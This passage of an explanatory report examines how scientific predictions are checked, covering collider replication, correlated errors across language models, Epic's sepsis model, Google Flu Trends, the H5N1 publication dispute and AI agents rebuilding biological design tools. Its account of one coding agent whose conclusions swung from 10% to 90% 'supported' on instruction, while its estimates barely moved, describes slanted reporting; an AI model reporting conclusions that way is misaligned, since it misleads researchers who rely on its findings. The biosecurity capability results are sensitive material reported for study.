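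Outsiders could partly check ATLAS's 750 GeV result with the data it had released. Davis, Fairbairn and colleagues (2016), in *The Significance of the 750 GeV Fluctuation in the ATLAS Run 2*, fitted a more flexible curve to the ordinary collisions, and the local significance dropped from 3.9 to 2 sigma. But Kavanagh (2016), in *Re-examining the significance of the 750 GeV diphoton excess at ATLAS*, tried a range of curves and got a significance close to ATLAS's, so the released data weren't enough to settle the matter.

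CMS and ATLAS tested their bumps at 750 GeV by collecting more collisions. By August 2016, CMS had about five times as much data at the same energy. Significance grows roughly with the square root of the amount of data, so the signal from a real particle should have grown from 2.9 sigma to more than 6. Instead, the bump shrank to 0.8 sigma, as CMS reported in *Search for high-mass diphoton resonances in proton-proton collisions at 13 TeV* (2016). The strongest bump in the new data, at about 620 GeV, reached up to 2.7 sigma locally but less than 1 globally, which often happens by chance. ATLAS's bump at 750 GeV also disappeared.

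ATLAS and CMS had done nothing obviously wrong. Neither had announced a discovery, and CMS had said it needed more data. The 2011 bumps that turned out to be the Higgs boson had been no stronger than these.

### The mass of the W boson

The disagreement over the mass of the W boson, one of the particles that carry the weak nuclear force, is too large to be due to chance. The Standard Model, the main theory of particle physics, predicts this mass from other measured quantities. In 2022 CDF published a measurement, based on old Tevatron data, that was about 0.1% higher than the prediction. The table gives masses in MeV (thousandths of a GeV). All but the CMS figures appear in *Falsifiable analog model predictions of W mass in CDF II and ATLAS* (2022), a speculative theory paper useful here only for its comparison of the measurements.

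| | W boson mass (MeV) | Uncertainty (MeV) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Model prediction | 80,356 | 6 |
| CDF | 80,433.5 | 9.4 |
| ATLAS | 80,360 | 16 |
| CMS | 80,360.2 | 9.9 |

CDF's value for the W boson mass is about 7 sigma from the Standard Model's prediction. Kotwal, who led the CDF measurement and so has a stake in it, takes this as a sign that the Standard Model is inadequate (*The W boson mass*, 2024). *High-precision measurement of the W boson mass with the CMS experiment* (2024) reports no such conflict. If the errors of CDF and CMS are independent, their values are 5.4 sigma apart, so at least one collaboration has almost certainly underestimated its uncertainty.

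High statistical significance doesn't protect against this kind of mistake. Junk and Lyons point out that 5 sigma all but rules out chance, but that an overlooked flaw in the method can produce a false result of any significance. Measurements of the W boson's mass can go wrong in many such ways. The W boson often decays into a neutrino and either a muon or an electron. The neutrino escapes the detector, so physicists have to infer the W boson's mass from the other particle, with help from theory.

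CDF's result is probably wrong, because ATLAS and CMS agree with each other and with the prediction. But the ATLAS and CMS results aren't fully independent, since both experiments study proton collisions at the LHC and rely on similar theory. CMS reduced its reliance on theory by using its own data to constrain the theoretical inputs. CDF can't collect more data to settle the question, because the Tevatron shut down in 2011.

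Physicists may also check a surprising result more carefully than one they expected. Junk and Lyons cite a study in which later measurements of some quantities tended to be close to earlier ones, although shared errors may account for part of this. Adding a secret number to the result helps, because the team can't tell whether the answer is the one they expected until they have finished the analysis.

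### Internal review and released data

Each collaboration also checks its own work before anyone outside sees it. At CDF, whose process Junk and Lyons describe as typical, a working group of specialists questions the analysis and may ask for further studies. The team must then present it again and answer every question before showing a preliminary result in public. Before publication, a committee of colleagues who did not do the analysis reviews the paper, and the whole collaboration gets at least two chances to comment. This can take years. Members who still disagree can take their names off the paper. The journal's referees often come from rival collaborations, which helps when thousands of colleagues have convinced one another of the same argument.

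The collaborations also reproduce results internally. A new graduate student who takes over an analysis usually starts by reproducing the previous student's result from the same data and software, which catches simple mistakes.

The collaborations increasingly release material to outsiders. Traditionally they published graphs and tables of collision counts. Some now publish the full statistical function behind a result, so that others can redo the last steps or test a different theory. The most complete option is releasing the data, simulations and code. Even then, outsiders usually have to start from data the collaboration has already calibrated, because repeating the calibration is too cumbersome. They also lack the internal review that would catch errors such as a missing correction.

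Fowlie sees a different danger in open data. Anyone with machine learning tools could search a huge public data set until something striking turned up. Fowlie suggests that researchers might have to register their planned analysis before getting access. The developer of a restricted model could ask the same of approved users, which would also give readers a record of what those users had planned to test.

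### Would a second AI predictor do the same job?

If a restricted model predicts that a new drug will not harm the liver, another developer could build a second model and run it on the same drug, and neither developer would have to release its weights. This would be a poor use of money if an outside laboratory could test the claim in a week, which isn't possible with a collider result. A second model would be most useful for predictions that are slow to test, such as those about harm that takes thirty years to appear, or for choosing which of 10,000 predictions to test first.

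The two predictors could safely share things like the questions and the type of computer chip, but they would need different developers, code and model designs. They shouldn't start from the same general-purpose language model or learn from each other's answers. Each developer should publish a commitment to its answers before seeing the other's, which would serve the same purpose as a blind analysis without relying on good faith. If the models can search the web, the developers would have to make sure the models can't find each other's answers there.

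Training data is the hardest thing to separate, because two companies can hire different engineers but must draw on the same scientific literature. To reduce the overlap, one model could learn mainly from published papers and the other mainly from raw laboratory measurements. A predictor like Scientist AI, whose training data would distinguish facts from claims that somebody made, might also make different mistakes from an ordinary language model.

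That separation is expensive. CERN could add a second detector without digging a second ring, and AI developers can save money in a similar way by sharing computers. Sharing data is riskier because the second model would learn from the same mislabeled samples as the first. Suppose the first predictor cost $100 million, half of it for laboratory measurements. A second one might cost $50 million if it reused those measurements, or $100 million with new ones. Repeating a random tenth of the measurements would cost about $5 million and show how often the originals were wrong, though it wouldn't reveal other faults in the model. In some fields a rival company will already have built a second predictor for its own reasons, so the extra cost would be small.

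How much a second predictor would raise the risk of misuse depends on how careful its developer is. If each model had a 1% chance of being stolen in a given year, and the thefts were independent, the chance of losing at least one would be 1.99%. If the second developer were careless and its model had a 5% chance of being stolen, the chance of losing at least one would be almost 6%. Vetting has the same weakness, because someone turned away by one developer can apply to the other.

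A predictor built only to check another predictor doesn't need ordinary users. Its developer could run it on lists of questions from a few auditors and release only the probabilities. That would remove most of the risk posed by users, but not the risk of theft. The developer could also leave dangerous pathogens out of the training data, but the predictor would then be little help in checking the other's results on pathogens, where a mistake might matter most.

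Even if two predictors agree, they may both be wrong. In 2003, four physics experiments reported evidence of 4 to 5 sigma for a *pentaquark*, a particle made of five quarks and antiquarks, at a mass of about 1.54 GeV. Six more experiments reported supporting evidence over the next couple of years. Other studies, many with far more data, found no sign of it, and physicists concluded that this particle does not exist. CERN found different, heavier pentaquarks in 2015. Junk and Lyons suggest possible reasons for the mistake, including poor estimates of the ordinary collisions, bad luck, and teams choosing which collisions to count and which mass to look at without blinding themselves to the results.

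Those ten experiments each collected their own data, but two models trained on the same papers might not be even that independent. If fifty papers repeat the result of one faulty toxicity study, both models may give a drug a 95% chance of being safe, and their agreement would mostly reflect the contents of those papers. A second model is a less useful check the more often it makes the same mistakes as the first.

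Disagreement is useful even when the models share most of their training data. If one model estimates the risk of liver damage at 5% and the other at 40%, at least one estimate leaves something out, though both models could be well calibrated if they were trained on different evidence. The developers can compare the models' explanations to find where they diverge, and a laboratory can test that point first.

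## What happens when a whole field relies on one predictor?

Laboratories that use the same predictor share its mistakes. A field can then publish many papers that agree with one another but contain little independent evidence.

### How much are ten agreeing studies worth?

Suppose ten laboratories measure how much a mutation raises an enzyme's melting temperature, and each result is typically off by 1°C. If the errors are independent, some are too high and others too low, so the average is typically off by only 0.32°C (1/√10). Errors that share a source cancel less. Their pairwise correlation *r* is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. If all the errors are about the same size, *n* studies carry the information of

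*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. Ten studies at *r* = 0.6 are worth 10/6.4, or about 1.6. Adding more barely helps, because the total can never exceed 1/*r*, which is 1.67 here.

The errors could become this correlated if each laboratory heated its own samples but used the same restricted model to convert a noisy instrument signal into a temperature. If most of the error came from the model, the ten papers would mostly repeat the same error, even though their different authors, samples and referees would make them look like replications.

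At *r* = 0.6, the average of the ten results is typically off by 0.8°C. If the errors follow a bell curve, a reviewer who assumed they were independent would report a 95% range that contained the true value only about 56% of the time. The reviewer couldn't see the problem in the data either, because a shared error moves all ten results together. They scatter by about 0.63°C around their own average instead of 1°C, so they agree better than ten independent results would.

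### How an error spreads

The simplest risk is that everyone who asks the predictor gets the same wrong answer. AlphaFold isn't restricted, but it shows what a widely shared predictor can get wrong. According to *The Role of AI in Facilitating Interdisciplinary Collaboration* (2025), it is much less accurate for flexible proteins, membrane proteins and complexes with several domains. *Proteins with alternative folds reveal blind spots in AlphaFold-based protein structure prediction* (2024) describes another weakness with proteins that can take more than one shape.

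Using a model to choose experiments can also hide its errors. Suppose a model recommends 100 of 1,000 enzyme variants and rejects the rest, and that 60 of the recommended variants and 45 of the rejected ones would survive heating. A laboratory that tests only the recommended variants will accurately report a 60% success rate, but nobody will learn about the 45 heat-resistant variants the model rejected. If most of those belong to one enzyme family that the model underrates, retraining it on the laboratory's results won't correct the error, because the results include almost nothing from that family.

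Errors can spread further when a model's predictions become training data for other models. Tan, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaFold Database Debiasing for Robust Inverse Folding*, tested this with four models that do the reverse of AlphaFold's task, taking a protein's shape and proposing an amino acid sequence that would fold into it. They trained each model once on structures from experiments and once on AlphaFold's predictions for comparable proteins. The two sets of structures differed by only about 0.2 ångströms on average, a small fraction of an atom's width.

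On new experimental structures, the models trained on experimental data recovered 34% to 44% of the amino acids, while those trained on predictions recovered only 17% to 28%. The model that did best with experimental data dropped the most, from 44% to 17%. AlphaFold's structures varied less in their angles and bond lengths than real proteins do, which a biologist looking at one structure would probably never notice.

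Feedback can also improve a model. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* describes how DeepMind used a trained network to predict structures for about 350,000 sequences, then trained a new network on the high-confidence predictions together with experimental structures. This improved accuracy considerably. Tan and colleagues, by contrast, were testing what happens without real measurements. *AI-Driven De Novo Binder Design*, a review of protein design, recommends using experimental structures wherever they are available for the most demanding design tasks.

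### Algorithmic monoculture

*Algorithmic monoculture* means that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The usual worry is that they will all fail together when conditions change. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that monoculture can do harm even when nothing unexpected happens.

In one hiring model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a more accurate algorithm available to both. The firms choose in random order, and each hires its highest-ranked candidate still available. If both use the algorithm, the second firm to choose gets the algorithm's second choice. If the second firm uses its own ranking instead, it often gets its first choice, because the first firm has hired someone else.

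The theorem requires two conditions. First, when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, the first choice on each list must be better on average than the second. Second, the firm that hires second must do better on average when the other firm used a less accurate ranking. Under these conditions, for any level of human accuracy there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm would do better to use, whatever the other does. Yet their combined hires would be better if both firms used their own judgment instead.

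The same thing could happen to two laboratories searching hundreds of compounds for the only useful one. In this invented example, each laboratory's own ranking puts that compound first half the time, and its wrong first choices are scattered. A shared model puts it first 60% of the time and second 12% of the time. If each laboratory tests the first choice from its own ranking, at least one finds the compound 75% of the time. If they test the model's top two choices instead, one each, they find it 72% of the time.

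Each laboratory still has a reason to use the model. If the other laboratory uses it, a laboratory has a 36% chance of finding the compound with the model and a 35% chance without it. If the other laboratory uses its own ranking, the chances are 45% with the model and 37.5% without it.

A better model would remove the conflict. If it ranked the useful compound first 70% of the time and second 12%, the two laboratories would find it 82% of the time by sharing the model. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates how large the overall loss can be in a similar hiring market and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk there. But these models score only the choices, whereas in science a failed experiment also provides information. Two laboratories that follow the same list learn about fewer alternatives.

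### Do different language models make the same mistakes?

Using several language models would help more if they failed on different questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked at random from the three wrong options. In a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when their designs differed.

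Random choice is a weak baseline, because people are also drawn to tempting wrong options. Still, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that the errors of nine models used as judges had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine about as informative as 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, compared with less than one expected if their errors had been independent. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), models estimated unknown quantities. Errors from different models had a correlation of 0.59, so 30 answers were about as informative as 1.65 independent ones.

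The average correlation between models can understate how often they all fail at once. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 missed the same 17 problems, or 5.2%, while a standard statistical model based on the correlations between pairs predicted that they would all miss about 2.3%. Some of the shared failures could be due to errors in the answer key, which would cause correct answers to be marked wrong.

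Forecasts are harder to interpret. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro about 568 settled Metaculus questions and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Spiro defined error as the forecast minus the outcome, so two forecasters who rightly give an event a 70% chance make identical errors when it doesn't happen. Part of the 0.77 therefore reflects chance in how the events turned out. The study found no sign that the models' biases had spread to human forecasters, but it had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated.

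### Are scientists studying fewer topics?

*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences. It used a language model to identify about 311,000 that used AI, then placed papers in a mathematical space where similar ones lie close together. Samples of AI papers were spread 4.63% less widely in this space than same-sized samples of other papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite one another. AI work was concentrated in areas with plentiful data. Hao and colleagues say they can't fully establish cause and effect, and most of the period they cover came before large language models.

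*When AI Meets Science* (Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas, 2026) found a similar pattern in 227 million works. In most fields, the share of papers on the five most common topics was about 20 percentage points higher among papers that used AI. This could happen even if AI drew no one away from other topics, because its methods may suit some topics better than others.

Studies of the wider literature after 2022 have had different results. Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, compared the vocabulary of 2.5 million full papers from 2015 to 2025. Topic diversity stayed flat in physics and mathematics. It fell in computer science, but the decline began long before ChatGPT. An apparent drop in biomedicine mostly disappeared when the researchers removed 105 stock phrases, such as those in licensing statements.

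*Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (Zheng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) followed 775,323 scientists, mainly in biomedicine. On average, they published in 2.3 fields in 2022 and 2.8 in 2025. Those whose papers showed the most signs of AI writing had already worked more broadly before 2023, so AI may not have caused the increase. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) found that authors who adopted language models were 11.9% more likely to cite books, which suggests that they drew on a wider range of sources.

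These findings can all be true. AI papers made up only 0.75% of Hao and colleagues' collection, so they could be narrower than other papers without visibly narrowing science as a whole. The studies also don't measure whether a field depends on a single predictor. Biologists could study more kinds of protein than ever and still get every structure from AlphaFold.

Topics could narrow further if scientists let AI propose the research. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, 2026) gave 12 models 102 papers and asked for new hypotheses. For the materials science papers, ten hypotheses from one model amounted to 2.9 distinct ones by a standard measure of diversity, and ten from ten different models amounted to only 3.6. For biology, the figures were 2.6 and 3.1. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI proposals with the papers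 that researchers went on to publish. The proposals were far less diverse than the papers, and using more AI agents helped little.

Reviewers could easily miss that proposals resemble one another. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out that a thousand ideas can each look new beside the existing literature and still be variations on a few templates. To detect this, someone has to compare the proposals with one another.

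### Illusions of understanding

Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, argue that AI tools can make scientists think they understand more than they do. *AI as a catalyst for transforming scientific research* summarizes the three illusions they describe:

- In an illusion of explanatory depth, scientists who model something with AI overestimate how well they themselves understand it.
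- In an illusion of exploratory breadth, they believe they are considering every testable hypothesis but consider only those that suit AI tools. Messeri and Crockett call the underlying condition a monoculture of knowing.
- In an illusion of objectivity, they assume that AI has no standpoint or represents all of them, although its training data and developers give it a particular one. This goes with a monoculture of knowers.

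The laboratory that tested only recommended enzymes could easily fall for the second illusion, since its 60% success rate doesn't measure what it missed. In *Doing more but learning less* (2024), Yale's announcement of the paper, Crockett also warned that replacing diverse standpoints with AI would undo progress toward including more perspectives in science.

AI doesn't necessarily make scientific methods more uniform. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) had two coding agents study whether immigration reduces support for social policy, using the same data that 73 human teams had already analyzed. Each agent did the task 20 times. Codex's methods were as varied as the human teams', and Claude Code tried almost three times as many analyses as Codex. Most of the agents' estimates were close to the human teams' estimates.

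This is good evidence against the simplest fear, that every agent would run the same analysis, but it covers only one question. The agents' conclusions were also easy to influence. When the researchers told Claude Code to look for supporting results, the share of runs that concluded the hypothesis was supported rose from 10% to 90%, while its estimates barely changed.

Another reply is that human scientists share biases too. Spiro found that the models' errors across five subject areas resembled those human forecasters made before ChatGPT. The models may have learned these errors from people, though five areas is a very small sample. Bisht and colleagues accept that individual scientists are often biased, but argue that science corrects them through criticism and replication, and that consulting more AI systems is unlikely to do the same if the systems agree for the same reasons.

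### When one shared predictor is better

A shared predictor can beat many poor independent methods if it is accurate enough. Suppose nine laboratories need to answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a compound is toxic. They can all use the same model, which is right 90% of the time, or each can use its own method, which is right 60% of the time.

| | One shared model | Nine independent methods |
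|---|---|---|
| Chance that the majority is right | 90% | 73% |
| Chance that all nine laboratories are wrong | 10% | 0.03% |

If the laboratories have to act on the majority's answer, they should share the model. Matching it by voting would take about 40 independent methods, and more if the methods' errors were correlated. But when the shared model is wrong, no laboratory disagrees. With independent methods, at least one almost always does. That disagreement is useful if the laboratories can test the disputed compounds, but less so if they can't, since random guesses would produce disagreement too.

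For language models, the evidence mostly favors using the best single model over combining several. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but voting didn't identify which one. Chen found that, on tasks with checkable answers, combining models rarely beat the best one unless something about the question indicated which model to trust.

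Those comparisons tested combinations of language models with highly correlated errors. A laboratory measurement can be wrong for entirely different reasons, so the comparisons don't show that a field needs no other evidence.

### Remedies

Laboratories can recover some of the missing evidence by testing a few candidates that the model rejects. In the earlier enzyme example, 60% of the recommended variants and 5% of the rejected ones survive heating. Suppose ten laboratories each plan to test 100 recommended variants but replace ten of them with randomly chosen rejects. Each laboratory would expect about 54.5 successes instead of 60. Together they would test 100 rejects, expect about five to survive, and have a 99% chance of finding at least one survivor. If they found none, they could be 95% confident that fewer than 3% of the rejects would survive.

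The laboratories should choose at random which of the candidates the model rejected to test, because a scientist's hunch may come from the same papers the model learned from. If they suspect the model is wrong about a particular enzyme family, they can sample more heavily from it, as long as they record each candidate's chance of being chosen. The method suits cheap tests on enzymes much better than treatments for patients, because doctors can't assign a therapy they expect to fail just to check a model.

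Other researchers also need to see the failures, which journals rarely publish. Bisht and colleagues propose a public repository where AI systems would register each hypothesis before testing it. Researchers could then see the unsuccessful attempts, and developers could train models on them. A restricted model's developer could first publish commitments to commercially sensitive entries and release the entries themselves later.

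Fields also need measurements that no developer has used for training. Tan and colleagues could detect AlphaFold's excessive regularity only because biologists keep experimental structures in a separate archive from predicted ones. Similarly, outsiders could check Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu cases from internet searches, against official counts. Researchers should choose some of these measurements without using the model, or the test set will have the same gaps as the training data.

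Labels would take the least work. A paper could state which model and version it used, and whether the model chose the experiment, processed the data or interpreted the result. A paper that used a restricted model should also include the model's original answers, because most readers can't query it themselves. Abstracts are a poor substitute for labels. Castro-Torres and colleagues checked about 348,000 *PLOS One* papers and found AI methods in 7.6% of the full texts but only 2.1% of the abstracts.

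If papers were labeled with the model they used, a reviewer could group them by model before counting them as evidence. If seven of ten equally precise studies used the same version and their errors had a correlation of 0.6, those seven would provide about as much evidence as 1.5 independent studies. If the other three were independent, the total would be about 4.5.

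## Does secrecy hide more errors than it prevents misuse?

When developers close a scientific model to prevent misuse, fewer people can look for its mistakes. The restriction is worthwhile if the attacks and accidents it prevents would do more total harm than the errors that outsiders would have found in an open model.

This comparison should count only the errors and misuse that secrecy affects. It should leave out errors that outsiders would find just as quickly by comparing a closed model's predictions with outcomes, and attacks that remain possible because the attacker could rebuild the model from a published description.

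As an invented example, suppose that closing a medical model leaves errors uncorrected that kill 100 people a year, and that misuse of an open version could kill a million. Closing the model saves lives on average if it lowers the yearly chance of such an attack by more than 1 in 10,000. If the attack would kill only 1,000 people, closing the model has to lower the chance by more than 1 in 10. People who agree about every known error could still disagree about how many people an attack would kill, or how much closing the model lowers the chance of one. Waiting can't settle the second disagreement, because a risk as small as 1 in 10,000 a year takes thousands of years to measure.

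| Term | What researchers have measured |
|---|---|
| Errors that secrecy hides | Error rates of some closed models that outsiders managed to test |
| Harm per error | Missed cases and false alarms, but seldom deaths |
| Misuse that restriction prevents | How much AI helps novices, and how well AI agents rebuild tools, but not attacks prevented |
| Harm per misuse | Mostly estimates from scenarios and past outbreaks |

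Capability tests are the closest we have to a measurement of misuse. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, found that non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for one hazardous laboratory procedure with AI models as with the internet alone, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. Few people who could write such a plan would want to use it, so the result doesn't measure how many attacks a restriction would prevent.

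### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends, which started in 2008, used Google searches to estimate what share of US doctor visits were for flu-like illness. Google wanted to predict the official figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which usually arrive about two weeks late.

Google's engineers chose the search terms by comparing 50 million candidates with only 1,152 official data points. With that many candidates, some will match by accident or because they rise every winter, as flu does. The engineers removed some of these, including searches about high school basketball. The first version still missed the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which came outside the normal season, and Google revised it that year.

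From August 2011, the revised version of Google's model gave estimates that were too high in 100 of 108 weeks. It overshot by more than 50% in the 2011–12 season, and at one point the following winter its estimate was more than double the CDC's. Its average error was 0.49 percentage points, compared with 0.31 for a simple projection from old CDC reports. Combining the two reduced the error to 0.23, so the searches did contain useful information.

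Outsiders could find the errors in Google Flu Trends because both its estimates and the official figures were public. *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013) compared the estimates with ten years of weekly health surveillance. But few people heard about the overestimates until February 2013, about a year and a half after they began. Secrecy can't explain that delay, since anyone could have compared the two sets of numbers.

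Secrecy did make it hard to find the cause. Google never published the 45 search terms it used, and the few examples it gave appear to have been misleading. One possible cause is that Google's search engine had begun to suggest related searches and possible diagnoses. People may have run searches for flu treatments because Google suggested them, not because more people were ill. Outsiders would have needed the terms and their weekly totals to test this properly.

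Google had a good reason to keep individuals' search records private, but that reason didn't apply to national totals for 45 search terms. Keeping the terms secret prevented very little misuse. Publishing them might have let pranksters inflate the estimates, but that would have been only a nuisance.

Google later rebuilt the model to include CDC data, according to Medical Economics. In August 2015, it stopped running the public website and offered the search data to institutions that specialize in infectious disease (*The Next Chapter for Flu Trends*, 2015). The company said the closure did not reflect a lack of confidence in the data's accuracy, according to MobiHealthNews' *Google Flu Trends website shuts down*.

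### Epic's sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection, and one in three patients who die in a US hospital has it. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large supplier of medical record software, released a proprietary model that regularly scores each patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

Researchers usually judge such a model by its *area under the curve* (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than one who doesn't. Random guessing would get 0.5, and a perfect model 1. Epic reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), by a University of Michigan team, reports an AUC of 0.63 for the same model across 38,455 hospital stays.

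The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases of sepsis, or 67%. It raised an alert in 6,971 hospital stays, but only about 843 of them, or 12%, involved sepsis. Doctors would have to examine about eight flagged patients to find one case. The model identified only 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not given timely antibiotics.

Epic disputed the study, according to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, a member of the Michigan team, attributes the gap to different definitions, without accusing Epic of miscalculating. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The model therefore learned to predict the cases that clinicians recognized, at about the time they recognized them. A later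 Michigan study supports this explanation. According to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*, the model did no better than a coin toss when the researchers used only data from before patients had received treatment or tests.

The Michigan team could test the model without its formula because it had the scores and the patients' records. Its study appeared about three years after the model's release, and publishing the formula might have exposed the problem sooner. The first version was a regression, which is essentially a list of inputs with a weight for each. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) lists the use of antibiotics as an input among the likely reasons for the first version's poor performance. A doctor who saw antibiotics on the list could have objected that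 patients get them because someone already suspects an infection.

Epic released a second version in 2022. It trains this version on each hospital system's own data and uses a clinical definition of sepsis instead of billing codes.

| | AUC reported by Epic | AUC found by outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 0.76–0.83 | 0.63 at Michigan, and 0.47–0.83 across several studies |
| Version 2 | 0.83–0.86 | 0.82–0.92 at four health systems |

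The wide range for the first version comes from *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, and the results for the second come from Wong and colleagues' study of 227,091 patient visits. The second version performed better than the first at every site. However, at a setting that caught 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The study excluded 10% to 30% of sepsis cases because Epic advises against relying on the scores in a patient's first hour without a blood count.

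Epic improved the model substantially without making it public, and this time its own figures agreed with the outside results. But as of August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organizations were still using the original, even though its errors had been published.

Neither study measured how many patients died because of a missed case or a false alarm, so the harm per error is unknown even for a closed model that outsiders have studied in detail.

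### How many errors remain hidden?

The failures of Google Flu Trends and Epic's sepsis model were discovered because other people were independently recording flu visits and sepsis cases. There is no such record for checking a model that predicts harm thirty years away. We therefore can't use known failures to estimate how many closed models have undiscovered errors.

Developers could estimate how many errors remain undiscovered by having two teams search the same model separately. Suppose one team finds 20 errors, the other finds 15, and five appear on both lists. The second team found a quarter of the errors the first team found, so if it also found a quarter of all the errors, there are about 60. Together the teams have found 30 different errors, which leaves about 30. This is probably an underestimate, because both teams will tend to notice the obvious errors.

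To estimate how many errors secrecy hides, researchers could randomly assign teams to receive either black-box access alone or the weights, code and data as well. If the second group found 40 serious errors for every 25 found by the first, the additional access would account for the difference. Researchers could start with models that pose little risk of misuse.

### The dispute over the H5N1 papers

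In 2011 the US government had to decide whether scientists should publish two papers on H5N1 bird flu. The virus had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, but it rarely infected people and did not spread easily between them. Teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had altered it to spread between ferrets, which researchers use to study human flu. The teams had submitted the papers to *Science* and *Nature*.

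The government consulted the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an independent committee. The board recommended publishing the general conclusions but leaving out details that would let someone repeat the experiments, according to the *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011). *One Study, Two Paths* (Holtcamp, 2012) reports that all 23 members supported this. Most scientists would then have had to accept results they could not replicate.

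The board feared a bioterror attack. According to Butler and Ledford's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*, it also feared that publishing the details would lead more laboratories to work on the viruses, making an accidental release more likely. The board judged that the harm "exceeded the benefits of publication", as quoted in *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments*.

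Others thought the details would do more good than harm. After a meeting at the World Health Organization in February 2012, 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries called for full publication. Supporters argued that the findings would help health officials watch for dangerous changes in wild viruses, and that countries would cooperate on flu only if they shared information freely.

The US government had planned to give the missing details to researchers who needed them. *Science* had agreed to the cuts provided the government produced a written plan for doing so. Ken Berns, a board member, later told Holtcamp that no good international mechanism existed and no agency was willing to take on the job.

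In March 2012 the board reviewed revised versions and changed its recommendation. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. NSABB (2012) explained that the revised papers did not seem to enable immediate misuse and that new evidence had strengthened the case for sharing them. Collins (2012) announced in *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review* that the US government agreed. The Dutch government was still using export-control law to hold back Fouchier's paper, according to CIDRAP's *NIH endorses recommendation to publish H5N1 studies*. Both papers appeared later that year.

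The delay also allowed a factual error to persist. For months, until March, the press and the public believed that the altered viruses were as deadly as the wild ones, according to National Geographic's *Why did a US advisory board reverse its stance*. Fouchier said that the board had misunderstood this too, because the original manuscript had not been clear enough. The board members had the full text, so secrecy didn't cause their mistake, but it kept the text from hundreds of other flu researchers who might have corrected them.

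No known attack has used either paper. This is weak evidence that publication was safe, because 14 years without an attack rules out, with 95% confidence, only a yearly risk above about 19%. It is also weak evidence that the board's first recommendation was wrong, since the board was worried about a rare disaster.

US policy has since moved toward reviewing risky experiments before they begin. Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, describes a series of policies that require extra review before the government funds such work. Early review can spare officials from censoring a finished paper. But Epstein notes that the 2024 policy covers only government-funded research, so it would not apply to a company that pays for its own.

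### Can AI agents rebuild a closed tool?

A developer that withholds a tool can't prevent much misuse if others can easily build their own. In October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute and the biosecurity organization SecureBio published *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether four AI coding agents could rebuild parts of three biological design tools.

The agents had no internet access. They received training data, 12 hours on one graphics processor, and either the abstract or the full text of the paper describing the tool. Each agent made three attempts at each tool with the abstract and three with the full paper, 72 attempts in total. The researchers compared each rebuilt tool with the original on one main measure, where 100% meant that it did equally well.

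| Tool | What the score measured | Agents' average scores, abstract only | Agents' average scores, full paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| A closed-source tool that designs molecules | Whether the molecules are chemically valid | 101–102% | 99–101% |
| ProteinMPNN, which proposes a sequence for a given protein shape | How much of the real protein's sequence it recovers | 68–101% | 77–110% |
| RFdiffusion3, which designs protein structures | Whether a protein could plausibly fold into the proposed shape | 0–20% | 0–23% |

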